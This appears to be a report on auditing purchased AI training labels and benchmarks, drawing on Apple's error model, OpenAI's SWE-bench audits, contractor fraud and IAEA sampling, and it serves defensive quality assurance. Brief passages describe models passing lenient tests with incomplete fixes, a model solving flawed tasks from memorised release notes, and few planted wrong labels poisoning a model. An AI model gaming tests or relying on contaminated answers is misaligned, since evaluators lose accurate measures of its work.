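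By contrast, Zhai and colleagues used 19 categories of defect, divided among the question, the solution and the answer. A buyer of labels needs far fewer, perhaps "misread the instructions", "factually wrong" and "too close to call", plus a sentence in the checker's own words. That sentence matters more than the category because it can show that separate defects are related. Suppose two checkers, weeks apart, each flag a comparison of responses about passwords, and both write that the label favoured an outdated hash in a prompt about the same web framework. Someone searching the notes could connect the two, which a count of defects would not allow.

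### Disagreement that is not error

Some people object to counting disagreements as defects at all. A preference label records what a person preferred, and two sensible people can prefer different replies. A buyer that drops every label its own raters would not have given trains the model on the taste of those few raters and treats their taste as a measure of quality. The agreement figures partly support this objection. OpenAI's researchers had written the instructions, so it is hard to believe that they simply made mistakes in a large share of their own comparisons. The model above assumes that every comparison has a single right answer, so it counts all such differences as mistakes and underestimates everyone's accuracy.

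How much experts can reasonably disagree depends on the question. In the internal medicine study, the three experts agreed closely on whether a question was negatively worded, with a kappa of 0.75, but they were unanimous on only 11 of the 85 questions when classifying the level of thinking each required. In Humanity's Last Exam, Zhai and colleagues found that doubtful answers in mathematics, biology and medicine could mostly be settled, and were often plainly wrong, whereas most in engineering and the humanities remained uncertain.

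Even in technical subjects, it can be hard to tell whether an answer is wrong. One corrected question concerns speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often the larger model accepts if the two models are identical. The original answer was slightly less than always, because the two run different calculations on the hardware and rounding differs. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly always, the theoretical result. An engineer could defend the original answer, and the fault is arguably in the question, which didn't specify theory or practice.

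Whether ambiguity counts as a defect depends on how the buyer will use the item. A graded task rewards only one answer, so it is defective if experts cannot agree on that answer, whichever of them is right. The one-fifth of questions that FutureHouse rated as nuanced are therefore defective as graded tasks. When experts disagree about a preference comparison, the buyer can keep both opinions or leave the pair out without counting it as the vendor's error.

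Raters need a third verdict, "no clear answer", alongside right and wrong, and its share should be reported separately. The danger is that tired raters will use it for anything difficult. A rater who knows nothing about password storage may treat the choice between two hashing methods as a matter of taste, and a deliberately planted error would then be left out of the count. Zhai and colleagues record the kind of specialist needed to resolve each uncertain item. A buyer could do the same, and send at least the items that involve security or safety to that specialist before finishing the audit.

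## Choosing which items to check: Apple's error model and OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

When a trusted rater checks 500 random labels from a batch with 2 percent errors, about 490 of the checks only confirm that the vendor was right. A buyer who can guess which labels are likely to be wrong can have raters check those and find many more errors for the same money. But the share of errors in such a sample no longer estimates the error rate of the batch. Apple has measured the gain on its own labelling work, and OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, shows how easily readers can misinterpret a figure from a selected sample.

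### Apple's error model

Apple has people judge search results for music, video and apps. An annotator sees one query and one result and rates the match on a five-level scale from "Perfect" to "Unacceptable". For the query "Master of Puppets", the Metallica song of that name is Perfect and a Taylor Swift song is Unacceptable. Experts who helped develop the guidelines audit some of the ratings and can overturn them.

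In *Generalizable Error Modeling for Search Relevance Data Annotation Tasks*, Peters, Hashemi and Rae (2023) trained a model on 42,611 audited ratings by 751 annotators in 23 countries to predict which ratings are wrong, but not what the correct rating would be. Its inputs include the annotator's error rate over the past few weeks, their time in the programme, the seconds they spent on the rating, the query's popularity and the rating they chose. The annotator's error rate and experience were among the most useful predictors.

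Peters and colleagues scored the model by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong rating above a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The model scored 0.75 for music and 0.65 for both video and apps. A single model trained on all three did about as well on each as a model specialised for it, so a company with several labelling projects may not need a separate model for each.

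These scores are moderate, but the model's ranking still saves auditors a lot of work. About 10 percent of the ratings were wrong, so 100 random checks would find about 10 errors. Checks of the first 100 music ratings in the ranking were more than four times as likely to find an error, which means more than 40 errors. The advantage shrinks further down the list. To catch 80 percent of the errors in the music test set, auditors would need to check about 3,000 ratings in ranked order or about 5,000 in random order. Checking 3,000 of the 6,151 ratings at random would catch only about 49 percent of the errors, so the ranking finds about 1.6 times as many for the same effort.

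Peters and colleagues give the 40 percent saving only for music, where the model predicted best. They calculated it by replaying audits that experts had already done, and a live audit could give a different result. Auditors who know that the most suspicious ratings come first may judge them more harshly, so the researchers advise shuffling the selected items. They also warn that the model can get worse because its predictions affect which ratings people audit. If the model predicts that an annotator makes many errors, for example, auditors will look mostly at that person's most likely mistakes, the person's recorded error rate will rise, and the model will predict even more errors. A buyer can avoid this by calculating each annotator's error rate from random audits only.

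### How SWE-bench Verified got its name

SWE-bench, which dates from 2023, is a set of coding tasks taken from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the code and a description of a user-reported problem, and writes a fix. Automatic tests that the model cannot see then check the fix. Each task is a prompt with a grader, like the tasks that vendors sell for training.

The tests come from the programmers who originally fixed the problem, and some tests require things that the description never mentions. One test requires a warning in the exact words the programmers agreed on in a discussion the model cannot read.

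OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company tried to remove such tasks. Its engineers first labelled 50 tasks carefully and used them as an entry test, much like gold items. Then 93 professional developers screened 1,699 randomly chosen tasks for vague descriptions and unfair tests, with three people rating each task separately. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three found a serious fault. This removed 68.3 percent, and 500 of the remaining 540 or so became SWE-bench Verified.

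### The 2026 audit

By early 2026 the best models solved about 80 percent of the 500 tasks, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from flaws in the tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team re-checked every problem the engineers flagged.

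They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4 percent). In 49 tasks, the tests required particular details of the code, so they rejected other correct fixes. One test loads a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so any fix that gives the function another name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked features that the description didn't mention. For example, one description mentions a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests check for three. The other seven tasks had different problems.

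OpenAI found faults in 59.4 percent of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks it audited, but that is not the error rate of the whole benchmark, because it chose those tasks for being hard to pass. A test that rejects correct fixes makes a task hard to pass, so the audited tasks are more likely to have that fault than the rest. Given the 82 faulty tasks, the error rate for all 500 would be 16.4 percent if the other 362 were all sound and 89 percent if they were all faulty. The second figure is very unlikely, but the audit alone cannot rule out anything between the two.

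Some of the other 362 tasks are probably faulty as well. If a test is too lenient, a model can pass with an incomplete fix, so an audit of failures would usually miss the task. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three of the projects to review fixes that had passed the tests, and reported that they would have rejected many of them. Maintainers can reject a fix for its style, so the rejections don't measure how many tests are faulty, but they suggest that some tests are too lenient.

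Models have been trained on the public code of these projects, so they can solve a faulty task from memory, which hides the fault. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes.

An earlier estimate shows how much the result depends on assumptions about unchecked tasks. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) checked 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, and judged 14 of the 40 (35 percent) invalid. Applying that share to all 85 gave an error rate of about 6 percent for the whole set, and extending it to tasks that only one or two systems had solved gave 10 percent. They concluded that the rate was between 5 and 10 percent, or 25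 to 50 tasks. OpenAI later found 82 flawed tasks among the 138 it audited. The two teams may have applied different standards, but Brand and Denain also assumed that every task most systems could solve was sound.

The 2026 result also implies that the 2024 screening caught at most about 93 percent of the faulty tasks. Even if all of the roughly 1,160 tasks that the developers removed were faulty, they let at least 82 other faulty tasks through. That is a good rate for human checkers, but most of the original tasks were faulty, so the 7 percent that they missed still made up a sixth of the final set.

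### Finding errors and measuring a rate

An audit meant to find errors should check the items most likely to be wrong, but one meant to measure an error rate needs a random sample. A vendor can lose its contract if the buyer confuses the two. Suppose 1 percent of the labels in a vendor's batch of 100,000 are wrong, and the buyer uses the military plan that checks 500 labels and allows up to 10 errors. With a random sample, the batch passes about 99 percent of the time. If the buyer instead checks the 500 labels that a model ranks as most suspicious, and errors are four times as common among them as in the whole batch, the expected number of errors is 20 and the batch passes only about 1 percent of the time.

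A buyer can do both jobs in one audit by giving every item some chance of selection and recording what that chance was. An item with a one-in-five chance of selection stands for five items in the batch, so an error in it counts as five errors. In general, if item i had a chance πᵢ of selection, the estimated number of errors in the batch is

the sum of 1/πᵢ over all the wrong items that the checkers found

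Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It fails if some items had no chance of selection, as was true of the 362 tasks OpenAI left out. Suppose OpenAI had also drawn 60 of those tasks at random and its engineers had found three faulty ones. Each of the 60 would represent about six tasks, so the three would add about 18 to the 82 known faults. The estimate for the whole set would then be 100 faulty tasks in 500, or 20 percent.

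A buyer of labels can plan for this from the start. Suppose a batch has 10,000 comparisons, a model marks 1,000 as suspicious, and the buyer can check 500. The buyer randomly picks 200 from the suspicious group and 300 from the other 9,000. The checkers find 60 errors in the first sample and 9 in the second.

The checkers found 69 errors in 500 labels, or 13.8 percent. This is far too high an estimate for the whole batch, because they read a larger share of the suspicious labels. Each suspicious label they read stands for five in the batch, and each of the others stands for 30. They found 60 errors among the suspicious labels and nine among the others, so the estimate is 60 × 5 + 9 × 30 = 570 errors, or 5.7 percent of the batch.

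The table compares ways of allocating the same 500 checks across this batch. It assumes that 30 percent of the suspicious labels and 3 percent of the others are wrong, and that the checkers make no mistakes.

| How the buyer spends 500 checks | Errors found, on average | Margin of error for the batch's rate |
|---|---|---|
| All at random from the whole batch | 28 or 29 | about 2.0 points |
| 200 suspicious, 300 others | 69 | about 1.8 points |
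| 400 suspicious, 100 others | 123 | about 3.0 points |
| All 500 suspicious | 150 | no estimate possible |

The split of 200 and 300 finds more than twice as many errors as a random sample and estimates the error rate slightly better. Moving more checks to the suspicious group finds more errors but makes the estimate worse, because fewer checks are left to represent the 9,000 labels outside that group.

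The random checks on unsuspicious labels also measure how good the ranking is. In this example, about 270 of the 570 errors lie outside the suspicious group, so the model caught only about 53 percent of all the errors. Because this estimate is based on just 9 errors in 300 checks, the true share could be from about 35 to 75 percent.

A buyer who wants to keep using a standard sampling plan can more simply draw the plan's random sample first and decide on the batch from those labels alone. The buyer can then use any remaining time to check the highest-ranked items, correcting errors without adding them to the sample's error count. If the buyer corrects the suspicious labels before drawing the random sample, the sample will measure the corrected batch and make the vendor look better than it is.

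*AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) used both kinds of sample to check facts about clinical trials that a language model had labelled. Experts reviewed the 40 labels with the lowest confidence scores and confirmed 35, then reviewed 24 random labels from the rest and confirmed all of them. The researchers concluded that the labels were about as accurate as fully manual work by two independent people. But the random sample was too small to support that, because 24 correct labels out of 24 are compatible with an error rate of up to 14 percent.

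### Screening every item with a language model

Apple's method needs thousands of past audits to learn from, which a new buyer does not have. A buyer can instead use a language model to check every item and have people review only those it flags as wrong. The model's usefulness, like a human checker's, depends on the share of errors it catches and the share of correct items it flags by mistake. Published rates for ordinary errors vary widely.

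*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the best results, from checking two datasets of English sentences translated into formal logic. About 42 percent of the translations in each were wrong. Google's Gemma 4 marked only about 3 percent of the correct translations in one dataset as wrong, though it called some others uncertain. It passed around half of the translations in each dataset, and over 97 percent of those were correct, which implies that it caught at least about 95 percent of the errors.

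Brunello and colleagues report that people could bring the first dataset to 90 percent accuracy by reviewing 20 percent of the items, and the second by reviewing 5 percent, compared with 76 percent if they reviewed the second in random order. Most of the gain comes from accepting the model's own rewritten translations without review. Only 58 percent of the second dataset was correct at the start, so correcting 5 percent of it by hand could not have raised its accuracy above 63 percent.

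*Adjudicator* (2025) tested models on 1,000 items, half of them mislabelled, and reports precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of errors caught). The table converts these figures into false-alarm rates and shows how the same models would perform on a more typical delivery of 1,000 labels, 20 of them wrong.

| Screen | Errors caught | Correct items flagged | Items flagged in a batch of 1,000 with 20 errors | Errors among them |
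|---|---|---|---|---|
| One language model | 38% | 20% | about 200 | 8 |
| Several models | 45% | 8% | about 87 | 9 |
| Several models and a knowledge graph | 98% | close to 0% | about 20 | 20 |

The single model would send people 200 labels to review, of which 96 percent would be correct. Reviewers would find 8 of the 20 errors, compared with 4 if they checked 200 random labels. The knowledge graph, a map of how the categories relate to each other, accounted for nearly all the improvement because it supplied a rule that caught every error of the most common type. Preference comparisons have no such map, so a buyer should expect results closer to the first two rows.

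The error rate of the batch matters as much as the quality of the screen. A 3 percent false-alarm rate is a minor problem when 42 percent of items are wrong, but in a batch with 2 percent errors the false alarms outnumber the real errors. If 97 percent of the items a screen passes are correct, that is a very good result on the logic datasets, but a buyer who accepted the whole 2 percent batch unread would get 98 percent correct.

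False alarms are usually more common than 3 percent. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) found that a group of models disagreed with 17.5 to 39.4 percent of the labels in four factual-consistency datasets. Experts found that the label was wrong in 28 to 62 percent of those disagreements, depending on the dataset. When the models were more than 95 percent confident, over two thirds of the disputed labels were wrong. Nahum's team treated every label that the models agreed with as correct, so the study cannot show how many errors the models missed.

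A screen that must be more confident before it flags an item raises fewer false alarms but misses more errors. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Label Error Detection Framework Applied to Arabic-Script HTR Datasets* (2026), a study of transcribed handwriting, the strictest settings raised few false alarms but caught less than 30 percent of the errors. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) compared its automatic signals with expert verdicts on 373 exam questions. The signals caught between two and four of the nine flawed questions, but nine is too few to give a reliable rate. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that no single method detected all the invalid questions in a set of mathematics problems.

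OpenAI also used this approach to audit SWE-Bench Pro, a newer test it had recommended after dropping SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of the flagged tasks broken. Five engineers per task, working in parallel, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

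This filter did not depend only on failures, so it could also find tests that were too lenient. The engineers named lenient tests as the most common problem in 9.4 percent of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1 percent. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so the 30 percent figure counts the other 445 as sound. Reviewing a random sample of 50 from those 445 would have shown roughly how many broken tasks the filter missed.

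Screens that learn from the delivered labels usually train a model on them and flag items where its prediction confidently differs from the label. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a dataset of 400,000 labelled documents, explains why this fails when errors are common and follow a pattern. The dataset's makers never specified the boundaries between some categories, so annotators made the same mistakes throughout. A model trained on those labels learned to repeat the mistakes confidently. The researchers concluded that only human review could establish the error rate.

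A ready-made language model does not learn from the batch, but it can still reproduce the annotators' misconceptions, so Brunello and colleagues advise testing a screen on a small calibration set before relying on it in a new setting. The buyer should draw that set at random from its own deliveries and include items that the screen passed, because a set of only flagged items can reveal false alarms but not missed errors. A good result would apply only to ordinary errors, since a random set will rarely contain deliberately placed ones.

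A screen can also be more useful for judging annotators than for judging single labels. In *Auto-Features* (2026), a study of how car adverts mention features, a language model relabelled all 5,440 records, and the researchers compared its labels with those of each of the 44 annotator accounts. Two accounts had kappas of 0.03 and 0.23 against the model, while people typically agreed with each other at 0.64. Manual review of the two accounts' 30 records confirmed that both annotators had misunderstood the task, and one had linked the word "Alarm" to a power socket and a leather steering wheel.

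The researchers replaced those 30 records with the model's answers, and overall agreement between people and the model rose from 0.687 to 0.693. This is weak evidence that the data improved, because labels copied from the model are bound to agree with it.

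## A 100,000-item order checked by a predictable sample

Apple and OpenAI chose which items to check so that they would find more errors. If a vendor can predict which items the buyer will check, it can label those well and neglect the rest. In a November 2026 article that Huxiu republished, the WeChat newsletter Z Finance claimed that contractors in China do this.

### The order

Z Finance describes a leading Beijing model developer that ordered 100,000 legal, medical and coding questions with answers, at 50 yuan each. The main contractor passed the work to regional firms at 30 yuan an item, and they passed it to campus agents and organisers of part-time work for 12 to 15 yuan. Students labelled the items in their dormitories for 1.5 to 3 yuan each, 3 to 6 percent of what the developer paid. Developers can usually check only 3 to 5 percent of a delivery, so the contractors perfect the first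 5 percent and use scripts to fill in the other 95 percent.

Z Finance credits this story to Silicon Star, another Chinese technology outlet, and does not name the developer, the contractors or anyone who saw the data. It also moves from this one order to a general claim about contractors, so it is unclear whether anyone counted the filler in these 100,000 items. The chain of subcontractors is easier to believe. Zhou and Chen (2023), in *China’s AI boom depends on an army of exploited student interns*, reported that vocational schools had students label data for technology companies and carmakers, and sometimes took a cut of their earnings. That supports the claim about cheap student labour but not the one about faked items. Still, the trick would work against any buyer who checks only the top of the file.

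### Why a larger sample would not have helped

Five percent of 100,000 is 5,000 items, ten times as many as the military plan requires for a batch of this size. If the vendor has perfected those 5,000, the buyer finds no errors in them.

Three items drawn at random would almost certainly have been enough. If 95 percent of the batch is filler, each draw has a 5 percent chance of landing on a good item, and the chance that all three do is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. In general, a buyer who draws n items at random from a large batch misses the filler with probability (1 − w)ⁿ, where w is the share of the batch that is filler. Seven random items have a better than 99 percent chance of including some filler if it makes up half the batch. It takes 44 if filler is a tenth of the batch and about 460 if it is one percent. (When the bad items are only a handful, the numbers become much larger, and nuclear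 inspectors have worked out how to handle that case.)

A random draw also removes most of the profit from cheating. A vendor that knows which 5 percent the buyer will read can skip the work on the other 95,000 items. Under a random check of 500 items that allows 10 errors, a vendor that scripted 3 percent of the batch and got all of those items wrong would fail about seven times in eight.

The checker still has to recognise filler, and a script can use a chatbot to fill items with fluent legal and medical answers. If a tenth of those answers were wrong, nearly 10 percent of the batch would be wrong, and a random sample of 500 would easily reveal the problem. If the chatbot were as accurate as the experts the buyer thought it was paying for, the batch would pass a check for correctness. The buyer could then object only if the contract required people to write the answers, and would need evidence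 of how the vendor made them.

### Drawing the sample so that nobody can predict it

The buyer should draw the sample itself, after delivery, from the whole batch.

If the vendor draws the sample, it can pick its best work. Z Finance mentions that suppliers that hear early about a developer's needs send in trial items to see whether they meet its standards. A good trial shows what the vendor is capable of, which is useful to know before signing a contract, but it is not evidence about the 100,000 items that follow.

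If the buyer chooses which items to check before delivery, the choice can leak. A fixed rule is no safer, because a vendor who learns that the buyer checks every twentieth item can take extra care with those 5,000 as easily as with the first 5,000. The buyer should first store the complete delivery where the vendor cannot change it, then have a computer pick the item numbers at random.

The buyer also has to sample from every file and every subcontractor. If one regional firm delivers late and the buyer samples only the items that have already arrived, the late items go into training unchecked.

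The buyer also needs to draw a new random sample each time a failed batch is resubmitted. Suppose 3,000 of the 100,000 items are wrong and the buyer finds 15 of them in a sample of 500. If the buyer returns a list of those 15, the vendor can correct only them and send the batch back with 2,985 errors still in it. Checking the same 500 items again would then find no errors.

Someone inside the buyer's company may also want the batch to pass. Z Finance, again citing Silicon Star, reports that some suppliers secretly promise shares or a cut of the revenue to people who influence a developer's purchases. Whoever chose the vendor should therefore not draw the sample or be able to redraw it until they like the result.

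The buyer should check the data before making variations of it. According to a Silicon Star article on Huxiu, a developer that buys 100,000 items may rework them into 300,000 variations. Each wrong item could then appear three times in training.

### Checking every worker

Suppose 200 workers each labelled 500 items, and one of them got every item wrong. That worker adds only 0.5 percentage points to the batch's error rate. If 1 percent of everyone else's items are wrong, about 1.5 percent of the whole batch is wrong. The military plan that checks 500 items accepts such a batch 86 percent of the time, and all 500 of that worker's wrong labels then go into training.

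If the buyer instead checks five random items from each worker, 1,000 in all, the sample is certain to include five from the bad worker, all of them wrong. A simple random sample of 1,000 would also contain about five of that worker's items on average, and would miss the worker only about once in 150 times. But the number would vary, and unless the buyer sorted the errors by worker, they would look like unrelated mistakes. Much of the benefit therefore comes from grouping the results by worker, which requires no extra checking if the vendor supplies worker codes.

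Five checks are much less informative about workers who are only partly bad:

| Share of the worker's items that are wrong | Points added to the batch's error rate | At least one error in five checks | At least two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 97% | 81% |
| 20% | 0.1 | 67% | 26% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 41% | 8% |
| 2% | 0.01 | 10% | 0.4% |

A buyer who finds two errors in a worker's five sampled items could read 20 more of that worker's items. If everyone else has an error rate of 2 percent, this rule would wrongly flag fewer than one of the 200 workers on average, so it would add little reading. At an error rate of 10 percent it would flag about 16, and the buyer might prefer to act only on three errors.

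The buyer should draw the five items at random from each worker's 500. A worker who knows that the buyer checks only the first few can label those carefully and rush the rest. If some workers labelled far more items than others, the buyer should also weight each checked item by the number of items it represents, as in an audit that oversamples suspicious labels.

### What clustering costs

Checking a few workers closely and ignoring the others is more convenient, since the checker can get used to each person's work. It also makes the estimate of the batch's error rate much less precise. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

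design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of items checked per worker, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, which measures how strongly errors cluster by worker. It is 0 if all workers have the same error rate, and 1 if each worker is always right or always wrong. For right-or-wrong labels, it equals the variance of the workers' error rates divided by p × (1 − p), where p is the error rate of the whole batch. Dividing the number of checks by the design effect gives the number of independent checks that would be equally informative.

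Suppose that 180 of the 200 workers are wrong 10 percent of the time, and the other 20 guess between two answers and are wrong half the time. The batch's error rate is 14 percent and ρ is about 0.12. If the buyer picks 20 workers at random and checks 50 items from each, nine in ten workers go unchecked and the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.12, or about 6.9. The 1,000 checks give about the same precision as 145 independent ones, so the margin of error rises from about 2 percentage points to more than 5.

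The formula applies when the buyer chooses at random which workers to check. Taking five items from every worker avoids this penalty, and in this example the margin of error is very slightly smaller than for 1,000 items drawn at random.

All of this assumes that each worker code stands for one person. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work, with criminal networks taking over the management of accounts. If five people share an account equally and one submits only filler, a fifth of the account's items are bad, and a check of five items will find no bad ones about one time in three. One person can also spread bad work over several accounts. To look for either problem, a buyer can also group errors by subcontractor, delivery file and time of day, if the vendor's records allow it.

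### Raters who let a chatbot answer

Contractors can also use AI to do their work without the vendor's knowledge. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reported for the news site 404 Media on contractors who rate and critique ChatGPT's responses. He spoke to three who worked on OpenAI's projects, some of which have more than ten thousand contractors. Two said that people had lost the work for using AI. One admitted using it and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, the vendor that employed two of the three, told Cox that its contracts prohibit the use of language models and that it removes anyone it confirms has used one.

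This is good evidence that the practice exists, because Cox also obtained internal documents with rules against it. It cannot show how common the practice is, because the firings include only people whom reviewers caught.

A random sample checked for correctness would probably not reveal that workers are using chatbots, because a chatbot's ratings may be right about as often as a person's. Chatbots also do well on clear-cut gold items, so a worker's gold score might even rise after they start using one. The buyer could add gold items that experts get right and popular chatbots reliably get wrong, after confirming that careful workers also get them right. A worker who repeatedly gives the chatbots' wrong answer on these items deserves a closer look.

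The reviewers need to see several pieces of work by the same person, because they look for repeated words, heavy use of dashes and suspiciously fast completion. The internal rules forbid them to use AI-detection software, which OpenAI's documents call unreliable, and tell them to judge "the overall pattern, not one clue". A single rating in a random sample cannot show a pattern, but 20 ratings from the same worker, with completion times, may. Reviewers must not tell workers what raised their suspicions, because workers who know the signs can hide them.

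When workers only choose between two replies, there is no writing to examine, but the buyer could compare each worker's choices with a chatbot's on close comparisons. Suppose honest workers match the chatbot 75 percent of the time. Over 200 comparisons, a typical honest worker would match it about 150 times and rarely more than 165, so 190 matches would be very suspicious. The method fails if the worker uses a different chatbot or changes some answers by hand. An honest worker may also happen to prefer the same replies the chatbot picks, so a high score justifies an inquiry but does not prove cheating.

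Cox also interviewed a fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies and described trying to sabotage training by choosing responses at random or deliberately choosing the worst one. The deliberately bad choices are placed errors, though crude ones. Gold items would quickly catch someone who did this all the time. But someone who is normally right 90 percent of the time and sabotages one comparison in eight would still be right about 80 percent of the time, and would pass a test that requires 14 right out of 20 about 91 percent of the time. The contractor doubted that the sabotage made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too. That is reasonable if several people judge each comparison and the majority decides, but if each comparison gets only one label, no other rating can correct a bad one.

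### Training with and without a vendor's data

Some Chinese developers run ablations on each vendor's data. They train two copies of a model in the same way, except that they leave that vendor's items out of the second, and then compare the two. Silicon Star describes a team that divides its model's abilities into more than 20 basic skills and 80 or 90 fields of use. The team adds data for one skill or field, adjusts the mixture and runs experiments to see which abilities have improved.

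An ablation measures whether the data improves the model, which is what the buyer ultimately cares about, and a supplier can't hide bad items from it by arranging the file. If 95 percent of an order is nonsense, the model will probably gain little from it, or get worse. That is a reason to doubt one buyer's argument in Z Finance's article that, with the budget already approved, buying more data could hardly make the results worse.

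However, a gain does not prove that the vendor did the work. Developers told Silicon Star that 10,000 to 100,000 good items can make a model quite good in a specialised field, so the 5,000 perfected items might produce a visible improvement by themselves. Filler written by a strong chatbot could help too. Z Finance says that Chinese teams used to train on other models' output and quickly reached 80 to 90 percent of the best models' performance. A buyer could therefore see a sizeable gain from data it could have generated itself for almost nothing. A fairer test would compare the gain from the vendor's items with the gain from the same number of cheap, machine-written ones.

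Small gains are hard to measure. If two models each answer 500 test questions and score around 60 percent, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 6 points, or less if they tend to fail the same questions. Results also vary from one training run to the next, so the buyer may need to repeat both runs. Testing ten vendors by leaving out one vendor's data at a time takes at least eleven runs. If two vendors supply similar data, removing either set may change nothing, and the buyer could wrongly conclude that both sets are useless.

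Z Finance describes the quality of such data as hard to assess. Developers often judge a delivery by eye or with a quick run on a very small model, and one developer may train on a batch and praise it while another finds it useless. Both can be right, because data that teaches one model something new may repeat what another has already learned. A poor result is therefore weak grounds for refusing to pay a vendor, unless the contract promised a gain on that model.

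The test questions also have to stay secret from the vendor. Z Finance reports that some data companies publish difficult benchmarks and then sell developers training material closely related to the questions. A model trained on reworded test questions will score higher without becoming more capable, so the ablation will overstate the value of the vendor's data. The buyer should measure the gain on its own unpublished questions and replace any that a vendor may have seen.

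## Sampling against a cheating opponent: nuclear safeguards

Random sampling easily catches a contractor who fills 95 percent of an order with nonsense, but it will usually miss the handful of wrong labels that may be enough to plant one unwanted behaviour in a model. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has long planned its inspections against this second kind of opponent, who falsifies as few items as possible and may know how the inspectors work.

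### From kilograms to a number of items

The IAEA starts from a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make a bomb. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) gives this as 8 kg for plutonium. For uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, it is 25 kg in highly enriched uranium and 75 kg in low enriched uranium.

Suppose a state stores 1,000 containers, each holding 0.8 kg of plutonium, and wants to take 8 kg without the inspectors noticing. Every container it tampers with is another that an inspector might open, so it does best to empty ten and leave the other 990 alone. The IAEA's *Safeguards Technical Manual* (1982) likewise assumes that a diverter falsifies as few items as possible and takes as much as possible from each. The number of items the state must falsify, D, is the significant quantity (here 8 kg) divided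 by the average amount in an item, rounded up, which gives 10 in this example.

Inspectors count finding a single falsified item as detection, so they fail only if their sample misses all ten falsified items. The IAEA decides beforehand what probability of missing all ten it will accept, and calls this probability β.

If the inspectors check n of the N containers at random, each falsified container has a chance n/N of being in the sample and a chance 1 − n/N of escaping. If the escapes were independent, all D containers would escape with probability (1 − n/N)^D. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the IAEA's formula:

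n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

With D = 10 and β = 5 percent, β^(1/D) is about 0.741, so the inspectors must check 25.9 percent of the containers, or 259 of the 1,000.

The chances of missing each falsified container are not quite independent, because a sample that has missed one is slightly more likely to include the next. The exact calculation therefore requires only 258 checks. Krieger and Burr, statisticians at the IAEA, found in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing* that the exact sample size was at most three items below the formula's in all cases relevant to safeguards.

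*Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines a more serious weakness, the assumption that every item holds the same amount. When the contents vary, the state can empty the fullest containers. If eight of the 1,000 held 1 kg each, the state would need only those eight, and a sample of 259 would miss them all about 9 percent of the time instead of 5. Training items also vary in their effect, so an attacker might need fewer faulty graders than wrong comparisons to have the same effect.

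The 5 percent risk comes from the manual's worked examples. In practice the IAEA commonly plans for a 20, 50 or 90 percent chance of selecting a falsified item:

| Chance of selecting at least one of ten falsified items | Checks among 1,000 items | Checks among 100,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23 | 2,207 |
| 50% | 67 | 6,697 |
| 90% | 206 | 20,568 |
| 95% | 259 | 25,887 |

If each inspection has a 50 percent chance of finding a falsified item and the material stays missing, three inspections with separate random samples will find one about 87 percent of the time. A buyer of labels has fewer chances to repeat the check because it wants to train on the batch within weeks.

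### Why the sample grows with the batch

An inspector looking for ten empty containers among 100,000 needs to check about 25,900 of them. The military plan requires only 500 checks for 100,000 labels because it tests the error rate.

Aslam, Popa and Rivest (2007), in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, compare sampling for bad items to looking for black grains in well-mixed white sand. If a fixed fraction of the grains is black, a handful is enough whether the sand fills a cup or covers a beach. Their rule of thumb is to draw a sample large enough to contain three bad items on average, which gives about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If 1 percent of the items are bad, that means drawing 300.

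If someone drops ten black grains on the beach, a handful is useless. The IAEA's formula gives the sample sizes for both problems, with a 95 percent chance of drawing at least one bad item:

| Batch | Checks needed if 1% of items are bad | Checks needed if 10 items are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 259 | 259 |
| 10,000 | 296 | 2,589 |
| 100,000 | 300 | 25,887 |
| 1,000,000 | 300 | 258,866 |

For a given number of bad items, inspectors must check the same share of a batch, whatever its size, to have the same chance of selecting at least one. That chance rises with the number of bad items. According to *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026), a 10 percent random check selects at least one of fifty bad items more than 99 percent of the time, but selects a single bad item only 10 percent of the time.

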